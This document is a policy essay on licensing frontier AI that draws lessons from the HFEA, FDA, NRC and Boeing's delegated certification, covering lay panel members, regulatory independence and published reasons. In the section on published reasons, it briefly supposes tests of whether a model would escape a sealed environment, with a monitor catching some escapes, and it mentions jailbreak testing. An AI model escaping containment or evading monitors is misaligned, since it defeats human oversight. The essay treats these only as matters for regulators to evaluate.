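Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, carry a small amount of their own DNA. Children inherit this DNA from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe disease. In mitochondrial donation, specialists move the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria. The child has DNA from three people, which is why the technique attracted so much public attention.

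Parliament allowed mitochondrial donation through regulations made in 2015, but the HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee must authorise the treatment for each named patient. Few regulators examine a new technology this closely. A legal adviser and a specialist adviser usually attend the committee's meetings. The law permits the treatment only to prevent mitochondrial disease, so scientists who would like to try it for infertility cannot do so in the UK.

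The results of the treatment were harder to find. The public learned of the first births in 2023, when the HFEA answered a freedom of information request from the Guardian. It said only that there were fewer than five and withheld further details to protect the families. Two papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* gave a fuller account in July 2025, describing eight babies. Until then, although the HFEA had been publishing documents about its decisions for years, outsiders could tell that it was approving cases but had no way to learn whether the treatment worked.

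Patient privacy is a good reason for much of this silence. There have been so few births that a date, a diagnosis or a home town might identify a child who has no say in the matter. The law treats fertility records as exceptionally private, and in practice hardly any professionals outside the clinic and the HFEA can see them. The Warnock report foresaw this difficulty in 1984. It wanted the new body to consider follow-up studies of children born through the new techniques, but recognised that such studies could mark families out as different.

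Privacy doesn't explain why the public had to ask, though, because the HFEA answered the request without identifying anybody and could have published the same answer beforehand. It could also have announced at the start that it would publish a banded figure every year, along with any serious safety concern, and leave clinical details for the journals. A fixed timetable stops people from reading anything into when the regulator publishes. Even a rough count of attempts and births would have been useful to women deciding whether to have the treatment.

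A frontier AI regulator would have less excuse for such a gap. Some incident reports would contain personal data or reveal a security weakness, but publishing the number of serious incidents involving licensed models would rarely identify a private person.

### What critics say, and what the HFEA lacks

Lord Winston, a pioneer of fertility treatment, sharply criticised the HFEA in a House of Lords debate on fertility law on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said that inspectors had called his laboratory the best they had ever visited, and that a different group gave it a terrible review a year later, although nothing the first group had praised had changed. A leading embryologist who worked with him gave up embryo research as a result. He thought some of the second group, who were in private practice, had been jealous.

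This account describes a failure that published procedures would not reveal, because both inspections could have followed every rule. It is a single account from the person inspected, so it cannot show that inspections are generally unreliable. The HFEA's committee chairs meet regularly to check that decisions are consistent, but they rely on what the inspectors give them. Occasionally sending two teams to the same laboratory, without telling either what the other had found, would be a better test of consistency.

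Winston's complaint about data is stronger. By his figures, clinics had about a quarter of a million frozen eggs in storage and had thawed some 34,000 in the past year, producing about 2,000 embryos and 900 pregnancies. Nobody could tell him how many babies had been born, which is what a woman paying to freeze her eggs wants to know. Baroness Blake of Leeds, responding for the government, agreed that up-to-date data should be available and promised to pass on his question. Winston concluded that the HFEA was "no longer fit for purpose" and that IVF should become a normal part of medicine without a special regulator.

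Two of Winston's opponents had ties to the HFEA. Baroness Deech, who used to chair it, said that people around the world admired and copied its model, whereas Winston had said that foreign specialists laughed at it. These impressions more or less cancel out. Baroness Nargund, a fertility doctor and current board member, gave stronger evidence: multiple births, which are riskier for mothers and babies, had fallen from 30% of IVF births in the 1990s to 3%. She attributed the fall to the HFEA's work with the sector. Clinical practice might have improved anyway, but the regulator had tried to reduce this specific harm, and anyone could check that it had declined. The government added that incidents occurred in fewer than 1% of more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation in 2024–25, though this is reassuring only to the extent that clinics report their mistakes.

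The HFEA's own chief complaint is that its powers date from 1990. Its main sanction is to suspend or remove a licence, but this can leave patients stranded halfway through treatment, so the HFEA has good reason not to use it, and clinics presumably know this. It can also attach conditions to a licence, but it cannot fine a clinic, a power it wants. More than 70% of patients now pay for themselves, often at clinics owned by large investor-backed groups, and a fine might be the most proportionate way to influence such companies.

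The HFEA's remit also has gaps. Apricity, which called itself the UK's top virtual IVF clinic, arranged treatment online through a network of physical clinics. It told patients a few days before Christmas 2024 that it would close on 1 January. The HFEA could not step in because it licenses the premises where treatment happens, and Apricity had none. Baroness Owen quoted a patient, then waiting for an embryo transfer, who felt "effectively abandoned". Patients had assumed that anyone selling IVF must be regulated, and having a respected regulator probably encouraged that mistake.

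The HFEA also has limited power over "add-ons", the extra treatments that clinics sell to patients despite little evidence that they work. It rates them on a five-point scale, but the 1990 Act does not give it an explicit duty to protect patients, and such a duty would support stronger action. The HFEA published proposals on all these points in 2023. In June 2026 the government accepted the case for targeted reform but said it had no time to legislate in the current parliamentary session.

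### Should AI have an HFEA?

Verity Harding, who directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge University, makes the best-known case for learning from this history in her book *AI Needs You*. She told TIME that AI is "too important just to be left to the AI community alone". IVF once caused both hope and dread, much as AI does now. A committee led by a philosopher listened to a wide range of views and set moral limits that most people could accept. Parliament then put them into law under a dedicated regulator. Harding thinks the resulting clarity helped British science and business, because investors and researchers knew what they were allowed to do.

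A different Harding, Baroness Harding of Winscombe, made a similar argument in the Lords on 8 January 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), she praised AISI's scientific work but objected that the institute studies what models do and not what they should do. She wanted philosophers, ethicists and social scientists to settle the second question, as Warnock's committee had. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026) records a request later that month for a similar commission on superintelligence. The government would not speculate about future legislation.

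The UK's experience shows that a new industry can survive strict licensing. Almost 21,000 babies were born after IVF in the UK in 2023, about one birth in 32. It is less certain that licensing helped the industry grow, since the United States also has a large fertility industry, whose reputation Deech described as that of a Wild West. Reviewers of Harding's book have raised other doubts. Aylett, in *How history suggests AI might be regulated*, finds it useful but politically blind. Exeter Cathedral's *Book Review*, discussing Harding's parallel with the treaty on outer space, points out that companies rather than states are driving AI, and that states seem unable to catch up as regulators.

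The 14-day rule is easy for inspectors to apply because anyone with the laboratory's records can count the days. When the committee proposed it, scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days, so for a long time the limit didn't restrict anyone. Biology had no obvious line for the committee to adopt, so it chose a defensible one because the public needed something definite. AI has no obvious line either, but Parliament could similarly choose a threshold of computing power.

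An embryo on its fourteenth day is at much the same stage whoever is growing it, but training computation is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. A threshold based on computation would therefore need frequent revision, and each revision would reopen the argument about where to set it. Even the 14-day rule is now under strain. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics is reviewing it, and researchers can use stem cells to build embryo-like structures that the 1990 Act did not anticipate.

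Fertility regulation and AI regulation also raise different kinds of question. How much respect an embryo deserves is a moral question, and a theologian or a social worker can contribute as much to it as an embryologist. Whether Ferrant's model would help someone attack a power station is mostly a factual question, which a commission of philosophers could not answer. Such a commission could still decide how much risk the public should bear and who should benefit, which AISI has no mandate to do.

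The HFEA oversees many clinics that perform much the same procedures, treating more than 52,000 patients a year in total. It can therefore spot clinics with persistently high rates of multiple births and compare this year's decisions with last year's. If it closes one clinic, patients suffer disruption but can usually go elsewhere. A frontier AI regulator would oversee a handful of developers, each with an unusual product. It would have few precedents, and withdrawing one licence might cut off millions of users. That would make it more reluctant to act than the HFEA is, unless it had milder sanctions from the start.

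Case-by-case approval also takes a lot of work. Applications for embryo testing are increasing, but the Statutory Approvals Committee already meets 12 times a year and, according to the September 2025 minutes, has no room for more meetings. The HFEA depends on clinics for income, and it was forecasting a deficit of £425,000 because they were less active than expected. An AI regulator funded the same way would lose money whenever it slowed the industry down.

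Fertility medicine changes more slowly than frontier AI. Parliament has substantially amended the 1990 Act only once, in 2008. That was workable for a while, although the Apricity gap was still open 17 months after the company closed. AI developers release new models several times a year, so an AI statute would have to let the regulator or ministers update the technical thresholds quickly, with Parliament able to reject a change. Deech wants a similar arrangement for embryo research, so that ministers could extend the 14-day limit without a new Act.

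Fertility treatment involves less commercial secrecy than frontier AI, though some exists. Much fertility research appears in journals, and the HFEA publishes data on how clinics perform. But Winston complained that manufacturers keep secret the ingredients of the fluid in which embryos grow, and a colleague of his found 302 proteins in one product that they had not known were there. Still, a clinic's licence rarely depends on information that would be valuable to a competitor or dangerous in the hands of a criminal, whereas a frontier model's most important test results may be both. The HFEA's format for giving reasons would still work for an AI licensing committee's own records, but the published version could contain much less detail.

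The Warnock committee made proposals for the UK alone rather than wait for international agreement. That was practical because IVF takes place in clinics that inspectors can visit. But a company can offer an AI model to British users from servers abroad, so a British licence would matter to it only if the UK could block access, penalise the company or make its customers insist on approval.

The Warnock model was also slow. The committee took two years, Parliament took another six to legislate, and the HFEA opened a year after that. At the same pace, an AI commission appointed in January 2027 would lead to a working regulator in 2036. Ministers who wanted the moral debate could hold it while a temporary body licensed the riskiest models under provisional rules, which Parliament could replace once the commission had reported.

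## Who decides: lay members, experts and independence

The HFEA has a lay majority, but other regulators choose their members quite differently, partly because they want different things from lay members. Often nobody has spelled out what those things are. In the United States, federal rules require each board that approves research on human subjects to have at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and at least one from outside the institution. For *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012), Klitzman interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of these boards. The people running the boards were often unsure who the nonscientific and outside members should be or whom, if anyone, they represented.

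### Four jobs for a lay member

One job is to judge what risk is acceptable. Suppose the assessors of Ferrant's model put the chance that it will help someone cause a disaster at one in a thousand each year. Specialists can produce and defend that number, but their training doesn't prepare them to judge whether the public should accept the risk. Stilgoe (2023), a professor of science and technology studies, recalls the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where leading scientists agreed guidelines for genetic engineering. Senator Ted Kennedy objected that the questions went far beyond their technical competence and that they were "making public policy" in private. Even where ministers have set the limits, somebody has to apply them to each case. That requires sound judgement and some experience of weighing one group's benefit against another's risk, and recruiters can look for both in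 an open competition.

Lay members can also dilute professional interests. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest* examined 34 voting meetings of a committee that advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on gastrointestinal drugs, and found that 24 included at least one member with a conflict of interest. Ties to a competitor of the company seeking approval were more common than ties to the company itself, so the bias could be for or against the company. The number of lay members matters more than their talent for diluting this bias, because there must be enough of them to change the result. Anyone without ties can fill this role, including a physicist on a medicines panel, so selection consists mainly of checking people's finances and careers.

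Making experts explain themselves takes someone who will keep asking until the answer makes sense, such as a retired judge or an engineer from another industry. An appointments panel can test for this at interview. One or two such members may be enough, because experts need to answer a good question even if only one member asks it. A rule against appointing any doctor or computer scientist would exclude some of the best candidates for this role.

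Representing the public is the hardest job to give to an individual. Suppose 70% of adults would refuse a certain risk and 30% would accept it. One adult picked at random would give the majority's answer 70% of the time. A majority vote would give it about 78% of the time with three random adults, about 92% with 11, and almost always with 99. Two lay members on a committee are far too few, and if they answered a job advertisement, they are not a random sample. In *(Re)defining legitimacy in Canadian drug assessment policy?*, technical members of Canada's drug assessment committees made much the same complaint about their two lay colleagues. But one technical member thought the lay members were legitimate because they had lived through an illness or watched someone they loved do so. That experience is a good reason to include them, but it doesn't give them a mandate to speak for the public.

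The jobs given to lay members can conflict. *Whose voices?*, a study of public involvement in planning health services, describes a "Catch-22" in which lay people must be ordinary to represent a community but cannot be effective if they are ordinary. Those who learn the necessary skills may become quasi-professionals who side with the managers. A licensing body would do better to appoint different people to different jobs and tell candidates which job they are applying for.

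### Five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Lay share | Power | Job it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay majority (HFEA) | More than half the members | Decides | Diluting professional interests |
| Lay minority (NHS research ethics committees) | One third of up to 18 | Decides | Making experts explain themselves |
| Consumer representative (FDA drug committees) | About one in 15 | Advises | Making experts explain themselves, if the member is bold |
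| Expert commission (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission) | No reserved seats | Decides | None of the four |
| Citizens' panel | Everyone | Advises | Standing for the public and judging acceptable risk |

A lay majority can outvote the specialists if its members agree with one another and understand what they are voting on, but a lay minority has to persuade at least some of the specialists. *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity* describes how this works on the committees that review research in the UK's National Health Service. Two members who have read the application closely lead a first discussion, the chair collects questions, and the researcher comes in to answer them before the committee forms its opinion. This gives lay members a natural chance to raise questions, since the researcher has to reply to the whole committee.

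Klitzman describes two federal membership rules for American ethics boards. One person can satisfy both, so a board of 15 could have only one member who is neither a scientist nor an employee of the institution. According to the National Academies, two national bodies have recommended that members of the public make up at least a quarter of each board.

The FDA's drug committees include a consumer representative by law, and since 1991 the agency has also appointed patient representatives. Neither has much voting weight because the committees are large. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings, which had a median of 15 members. The committees only advise, although the FDA's later action matched 85% of their recommendations. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval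 et al., 2023) found that the agency leaned towards approval when it departed from its advisers' recommendations, and that it consulted them less often over time.

These representatives are not always independent either. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) traced the affiliations of 98 patient and 39 consumer representatives who attended 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies that year. At 11%, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review. On the nervous system drugs committee, consumer representatives had industry-funded affiliations at 89% of meetings. These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers assumed a group had no such donors when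 they couldn't identify any.

A tie of this kind doesn't show that anyone voted differently. Kanter and Mankowitz note that at least 60% of committee votes are not unanimous, but that would include a vote of 13 to two, which one representative could not have changed. The more worrying finding is that meeting records often left the affiliations out. The section of the FDA's disclosure form that covers them, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form. The conflict rules were written with scientists in mind, whose ties are usually direct payments, whereas a lay member's ties tend to run through a charity.

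The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, reserves no seats for lay members. The President nominates its five commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The law does not require commissioners to be engineers, though people often call the NRC an expert commission, and some commissioners have come from the staff of Congress. Much of the technical knowledge comes from the agency's employees and a separate advisory committee on reactor safety. The public influences the NRC through elected politicians and, in some cases, hearings.

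The organisers of a citizens' panel send invitations at random, then select from the replies a group that resembles the population in age, sex, education and so on. The members question specialists for several days before making recommendations. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments are worth their cost, once ran a similar body, a Citizens Council of 30 people, though its members had applied for their places. In 2006 most of the council favoured a "rule of rescue", which gives extra weight to saving identifiable people in immediate danger. NICE did not adopt the rule, explaining that the anonymous patients who would lose out had nobody to argue for them.

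NICE may well have been right, and it gave a reason that anyone could challenge. But the case shows how little power such a panel has when the body that convened it disagrees. For frontier AI, a panel of 99 people could usefully meet every year or two to discuss how much risk the public would accept and for what benefits. It could not consider each of Ferrant's applications, and it would have disbanded long before anyone could ask its members to account for a bad decision.

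### What lay members do in meetings

Most of the direct evidence on lay members comes from ethics boards, which researchers have studied more closely than licensing bodies. For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) recorded 17 meetings at large American research centres and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Boards seldom made community members the lead reviewer of an application, and the members themselves were hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than others in the same position. They contributed much more when they had no assigned role, focusing on what the consent form told participants. The researchers concluded that community members offered a nonscientist's view of the research more than a community's.

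Most members, lay or expert, say little. In *The Silent Majority*, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) found that chairs and lead reviewers did most of the talking on boards at eight leading medical centres. They suggest that boards, which often have 15 or more members, might manage with fewer. Smaller boards would save time, but the suggestion assumes that silent members make no difference. A specialist who has to present a case to five outsiders may prepare it more carefully even if none of them speaks, and a recording of the meeting would not show this.

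*Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) links how much panel members spoke to how they voted. It analyses 658,954 words from 49 meetings held between 2011 and 2016. Three-quarters of the voters were doctors. Statisticians spoke about 373 words more than doctors on average. Members who were neither doctors nor statisticians spoke about 213 words fewer than doctors but, after adjustment for other differences, had more than twice the doctors' odds of voting against approval. The panels recommended approval in 43 of the 49 meetings, so these members' votes against approval often went against the panel's recommendation.

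However, these members were engineers, pharmacists, epidemiologists, bioethicists and other professionals, not lay people. The result therefore supports mixing professions, and supports lay membership only by analogy. It also doesn't show that the votes against approval were correct. An outsider may notice a flaw that the specialists have learned to overlook, or may be more nervous about an unfamiliar device. Comparing the votes with the devices' later safety records would help show which explanation is right.

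The same transcripts suggest that serving on a panel gives people more influence than speaking at its public hearing. Panel members questioned speakers from the public hearing at only ten of the 49 meetings, and patients at only two.

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies from around the world, half of them surveys. Several found that scientists dominated discussions, sometimes at the expense of other members. The review found little evidence about which mix of members makes a board most effective. A new licensing body could begin to gather that evidence by giving the same past case files to panels with different shares of lay members and comparing their decisions.

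So far, the case for lay members rests mainly on argument. The evidence does show that appointing them achieves little if the chair does not treat them as full members in meetings.

### Knowledge, deference and class

Lay members such as schoolteachers probably can't assess a frontier model, as critics suspect, but their job may not require it. To judge whether a risk is acceptable, they need to know what the tests found, how uncertain the findings are and who would be harmed, and the staff ought to be able to explain that in plain English. Training would help too. In an earlier survey of 32 lay members that Klitzman cites, 78% wanted more education. Yet in *A Cross Sectional Survey of Recruitment Practices, Supports, and Perceived Roles* (Nicholls, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed people familiar with recruitment to American ethics boards, over 75% of the 76 respondents said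 that lay members got no training beyond what other members received.

The form of the evidence also affects how much lay members contribute. *Understanding the role of qualitative evidence synthesis* reports on British committees that write health and care guidelines. Members noticed that lay colleagues joined in more when the committee papers included summaries of patient interviews, while statistics tended to shut them out. This finding has limited use for AI, because most evidence on whether a model can help an attacker will remain technical. A lay member of Ferrant's panel could contribute a lot on how the model affects its users, but less on whether the cyber tests were hard enough. Expecting lay members to check the tests wastes their time and gives the public false comfort.

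The evidence for deference is stronger. In the survey of 32 lay members, 88% had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists on their board. Tumilty and colleagues report that most lay members focus on the consent form and rely heavily on the scientists for everything else. *Enhancing patient and public contribution in health outcome selection* describes a committee that was writing a guideline on critically ill babies and whose lay members were relatives of such patients. The health professionals questioned one another but rarely asked the relatives for their opinions, partly because the professionals felt their own duty was to the baby.

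Much of this depends on how a committee works, which a chair can change. Klitzman found boards whose chairs regularly called on community members, and one board that gave those members' views extra weight and postponed an application if they found the consent form unclear. Making lay members lead reviewers is less promising, given how reluctant the people in Lidz's study were to do it. Members could instead write down provisional votes before the discussion and all vote at the same time afterwards. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues cite an earlier finding that where panel members sat, which may determine the order of speaking and voting, affected how they voted.

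How members see their own role may also matter. One study in Tumilty's review compared nonscientists on ethics boards with members of community advisory boards. The nonscientists saw themselves as lacking expertise, while the advisory board members saw themselves as experts on their communities. The title "lay member" also defines people by the expertise they lack, and a licensing body might get more from its lay members if it gave each of them a defined task.

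The complaint that lay members come from a narrow class is largely true. Of the 32 surveyed, 72% had an advanced degree. Nicholls and colleagues found that boards most often recruited through referrals from existing members, which tends to bring in similar people. Klitzman's interviewees described a malpractice lawyer, a retired director of research, and a former board administrator who was now office manager at a company whose studies the same board reviewed. Some clergy had helped to recruit research subjects from their congregations, a role nearly opposite to the one the rules intended.

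How closely lay members need to resemble the public depends on their job. A malpractice lawyer is probably excellent at making doctors explain themselves, and nobody should replace him with someone more typical. But a panel of affluent graduates may misjudge what risk is acceptable to people who would lose their jobs or their water supply if something went wrong. Open advertising, proper pay and daytime childcare would widen the range of applicants somewhat. Only random selection comes close to representing the whole public, and even then the people who accept the invitation differ from those who do not.

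### Independence from applicants

A well-chosen panel can still favour the companies that pay for its work or the minister who appoints it. Reducing one of these risks can increase the other. For instance, funding a regulator through industry fees makes it less dependent on the Treasury but more dependent on the industry.

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, because reviews were slow and public money was short. Fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human medicines. In exchange, the agency accepts targets, such as deciding on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within about ten months of accepting them for review, and it renegotiates the arrangement with the industry every five years. Reviews became faster, but Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs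 the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data.

The danger probably comes less from industry funding itself than from companies' power to negotiate over it. The NRC also recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress sets that budget and the companies have to pay. A frontier AI regulator would need this separation more than most because it would have so few payers. If five developers contributed equally, losing one would cost the regulator a fifth of its income, and Ferrant could make that threat implicitly. Parliament could collect a compulsory levy from developers and vote the regulator a fixed budget for several years, regardless of how many applications it received or approved.

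Staff may also hope to work for the companies they assess. Bien and Prasad reported in the *BMJ* in 2016 that, of 26 doctors who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA and then left, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry. That alone is little evidence of bias, since drug companies are the obvious employers for people with this knowledge, and an ambitious reviewer might try to impress them by being rigorous. Tabakovic and Wollmann's 2018 study of American patent examiners is more troubling, because it found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

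Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of their best-paid job options are at the companies that would apply for licences. A long ban on moving to industry would therefore deter many of the people the regulator most needs. A ban of perhaps a year would deter fewer of them, and could be combined with a rule that nobody may discuss a job with an applicant while handling its file. The regulator could also publish where its senior assessors go next. Appointing people from industry needs similar care. California's proposed Board of Frontier Models would have reserved seats for people from the field, who would bring up-to-date knowledge but also have friends in the industry they were regulating.

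A regulator that lacks staff may also let the manufacturer do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised employees of aircraft makers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any official could, and the FAA could not employ enough engineers to replace them. But the manufacturer pays them and decides their promotions.

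Boeing's 737 MAX showed how letting a company's employees act for its regulator can fail. To make the aircraft handle like earlier versions, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

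An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about Boeing's MCAS software to judge whether it was safe to delegate the work of reviewing it. Boeing had told the FAA about an early, weaker version but disclosed much less after making the software more powerful. The FAA's lack of knowledge was arguably a worse failure than the delegation. A regulator can reasonably leave routine checks to a manufacturer, but it has to decide for itself which checks are routine, which requires its own engineers and the manufacturer's full test results.

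Congress tightened the delegation system in December 2020 but did not abolish it. The FAA now has to approve the individuals who act for it, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue final safety certificates for some newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. This lets the FAA compare its own findings directly with Boeing's, which is a sensible way to restore trust gradually.

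Ferrant's licensing body would face the same temptation. Ferrant has more computers and engineers than the body does, and earlier access to its own model, so letting the company run the tests and submit the results would be cheaper. The body could accept this for most tests if it repeated a random sample itself, without telling Ferrant which ones. It should not let Ferrant decide whether an update is too minor to report, because that was roughly the judgement that went wrong with MCAS.

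### Independence from ministers

The NRC had stronger formal protection from politicians than most British regulators have. By statute, the President could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 13 June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission under President Biden, in an email that gave no cause. Hanson said the dismissal was contrary to law. Three weeks earlier President Trump had ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. No public evidence links the dismissal to a particular licence, but the remaining commissioners could see that a colleague had lost his job without any finding against him.

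The Supreme Court has since made such dismissals much easier to defend. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, it held that Congress could not restrict the President's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the President, who must be free to remove them. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on which independent commissions had relied.

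The case concerned only FTC commissioners, and the Court did not rule on the NRC. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026), however, lists the NRC among the agencies whose members the President can now remove at will. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious, describing similar protections elsewhere as on "precarious legal footing". The broader reading seems likely to prevail because the Court treated making binding rules and deciding cases against private parties as executive power, and the NRC does both. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the ruling could be used against the NRC.

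The majority's argument about accountability has some force, because voters can punish a President for a reckless regulator but can't punish a commissioner whom nobody can remove. In Bovens's terms, though, removal at will supplies the consequences without the explanation, the questions or the judgement. Hanson did not have to justify any decision before he lost his post. A commissioner in that position learns to avoid displeasing the President rather than to give good reasons for decisions.

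Eleven former members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which has the same removal clause as the FTC, made a related argument to the Court. According to Mondaq's *Slaughtering The Independent Agency?*, they said that protection from removal had allowed economic and engineering expertise to guide decisions, and that without it the commission could become partisan. They were defending an institution they had helped to run. Still, reactors and power lines last for decades, and a licensing policy that changes with each President would hurt companies as well as the public.

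In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve and upheld its governors' protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". The dissenting justices asked why only the body that influences monetary policy should qualify. A new American licensing body for AI would have no such tradition, so Congress should assume that the President could dismiss its members.

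According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. If a licensing body had both rules and the President dismissed its minority members, it could no longer approve anything, which might be tolerable, but it also could not suspend a dangerous licence. To avoid this, Congress could let the staff suspend licences in an emergency and apply the stricter voting rules only to approvals.

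The UK has no equivalent constitutional obstacle to protecting a regulator's members from removal, though a later Parliament can take that protection away. Ministers can also influence a regulator without changing the law. In January 2025 the government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices large technology companies, because it wanted more emphasis on economic growth. The interim successor had previously run Amazon's British business. Nobody had to show that the old chair had done anything wrong or that the new one would favour a former employer, which made the change easy to make and hard to assess.

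A British AI licensing body could make pressure from ministers more visible. Members could serve a single term of six or seven years, so that nobody needed to please a minister to be reappointed. Their terms could end in different years, which would stop one government from replacing them all at once. A minister who wanted to remove a member early could be required to publish the grounds and defend them before a select committee, with the member present to reply.

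## Published reasons and what may be withheld

An independent panel can still make a bad decision, and outsiders are more likely to notice if it publishes its reasons, meaning the facts it found, the considerations it weighed and why they led to the decision. Much of the evidence about a frontier model is secret, some of it rightly, so a licensing body must work out how much it can withhold before its published reasons stop being useful.

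### What counts as open reasons

Suppose Ferrant's assessors ran 400 tests to see whether its model would escape from a sealed test environment. The licensing body could publish a press statement, the 400 test transcripts, or a recording of the panel's meeting. A statement that the model had met rigorous safety standards would give critics nothing to examine. A specialist could learn a lot from the transcripts, but not how many escapes the panel was prepared to tolerate. The recording would include guesses and arguments that members later dropped, and a listener might not be able to tell which argument had won the vote.

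Published reasons would state how many escapes occurred, how many a monitor caught, and why the panel accepted the remaining risk. They are shorter than the transcripts and the recording, and they commit the panel to a position it may have to defend later.

### What a duty to give reasons does

Writing down the reasons for a decision can change it. A panel member may feel fairly sure that a model is safe until she has to finish the sentence "we accept this risk because" and realises that the tests covered a different risk. This works only if the panel agrees its reasons before it announces the result, since capable staff can justify almost any decision afterwards.

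Reasons also help courts review decisions, since a judge can hardly tell whether a body ignored an important fact if the body never stated which facts it relied on. English law has no general rule that public bodies must give reasons, although judges often require them where fairness demands it. A licensing statute should therefore impose the duty expressly, as the EU treaties do for the EU's own legal acts.

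Comparing cases also requires published reasons. Suppose the body refuses one developer because testers found a general-purpose jailbreak in six hours, then approves another whose model they jailbroke in five. There may be a good explanation, such as a much narrower range of customers, but without published reasons nobody would know to ask for it. The HFEA's reasons are less useful for comparing cases because it writes them mainly for the applicant.

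The duty to publish reasons takes up staff time and can produce uninformative reasons. Lawyers tend to favour standard phrases that are hard to challenge, and a panel that wrote "having considered all the evidence" in every decision would technically comply. A statute could make this harder by requiring the panel to set out the strongest evidence against its decision and explain why that evidence did not prevail.

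### European reports and American letters

Medicines regulators have long explained decisions that rest on commercially secret files. Under the EU's 2004 medicines regulation, the European Medicines Agency publishes an assessment report on each medicine it recommends, after removing commercially confidential information. The report covers the evidence on quality, safety and efficacy, explains how the agency's scientific committee balanced benefits against risks, and includes a summary for the general public. If committee members disagree, the committee's opinion records the minority's position and the reasons for it.

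The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the European agency also publishes reports with detailed reasons for refusals. If a company withdraws its application before the committee gives an opinion, the regulation still requires the agency to publish any assessment report it has, so withdrawing may not keep a bad assessment secret.

American practice was much less open about refusals. The FDA publishes its reviews of drugs it approves. When it cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" (CRL) listing the problems. *FDA to publish CRLs promptly* (2025), from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, explains that the FDA traditionally released these letters only after it had approved the drug. The public could therefore read about problems that a company had since fixed, but usually not about those that had kept a drug off the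 market.

Companies were free to announce refusals in their own words. In a study published in the *BMJ* in 2015, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 refusal letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. The letters were secret, so only people with access to the agency's files could have made the comparison. The companies issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and for another 13 the release matched none of the FDA's statements. In these 24 cases, a reader of the company's announcements would have learned none of the agency's reasons.

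The letters contained 687 statements of reasons, and the press releases matched 93 of them, or 14%. The proportion was about the same for statements on safety (22 of 150) and on efficacy (30 of 191). Press releases are short, and some of the omissions were probably minor. Companies disclosed one of the most consequential points more often. When the FDA had asked for a new clinical trial, 19 of 32 press releases mentioned it. But seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company disclosed this. The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015) adds that no company published its letter.

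A later study, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), examined an earlier stage, when the FDA can refuse to review an application. It found that companies had disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals and 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons for them. Most of the reasons were scientific rather than clerical. Applicants' own accounts are therefore a poor substitute for the regulator's.

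### The FDA's attempt at openness

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing refusal letters, but the agency did not act on it. Industry objected that the letters contained confidential information. *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by the campaigner Josh Morrison, quotes Scott Gottlieb, a later FDA commissioner, as saying that the obstacle was always the number of staff needed to redact the letters, not industry's objections.

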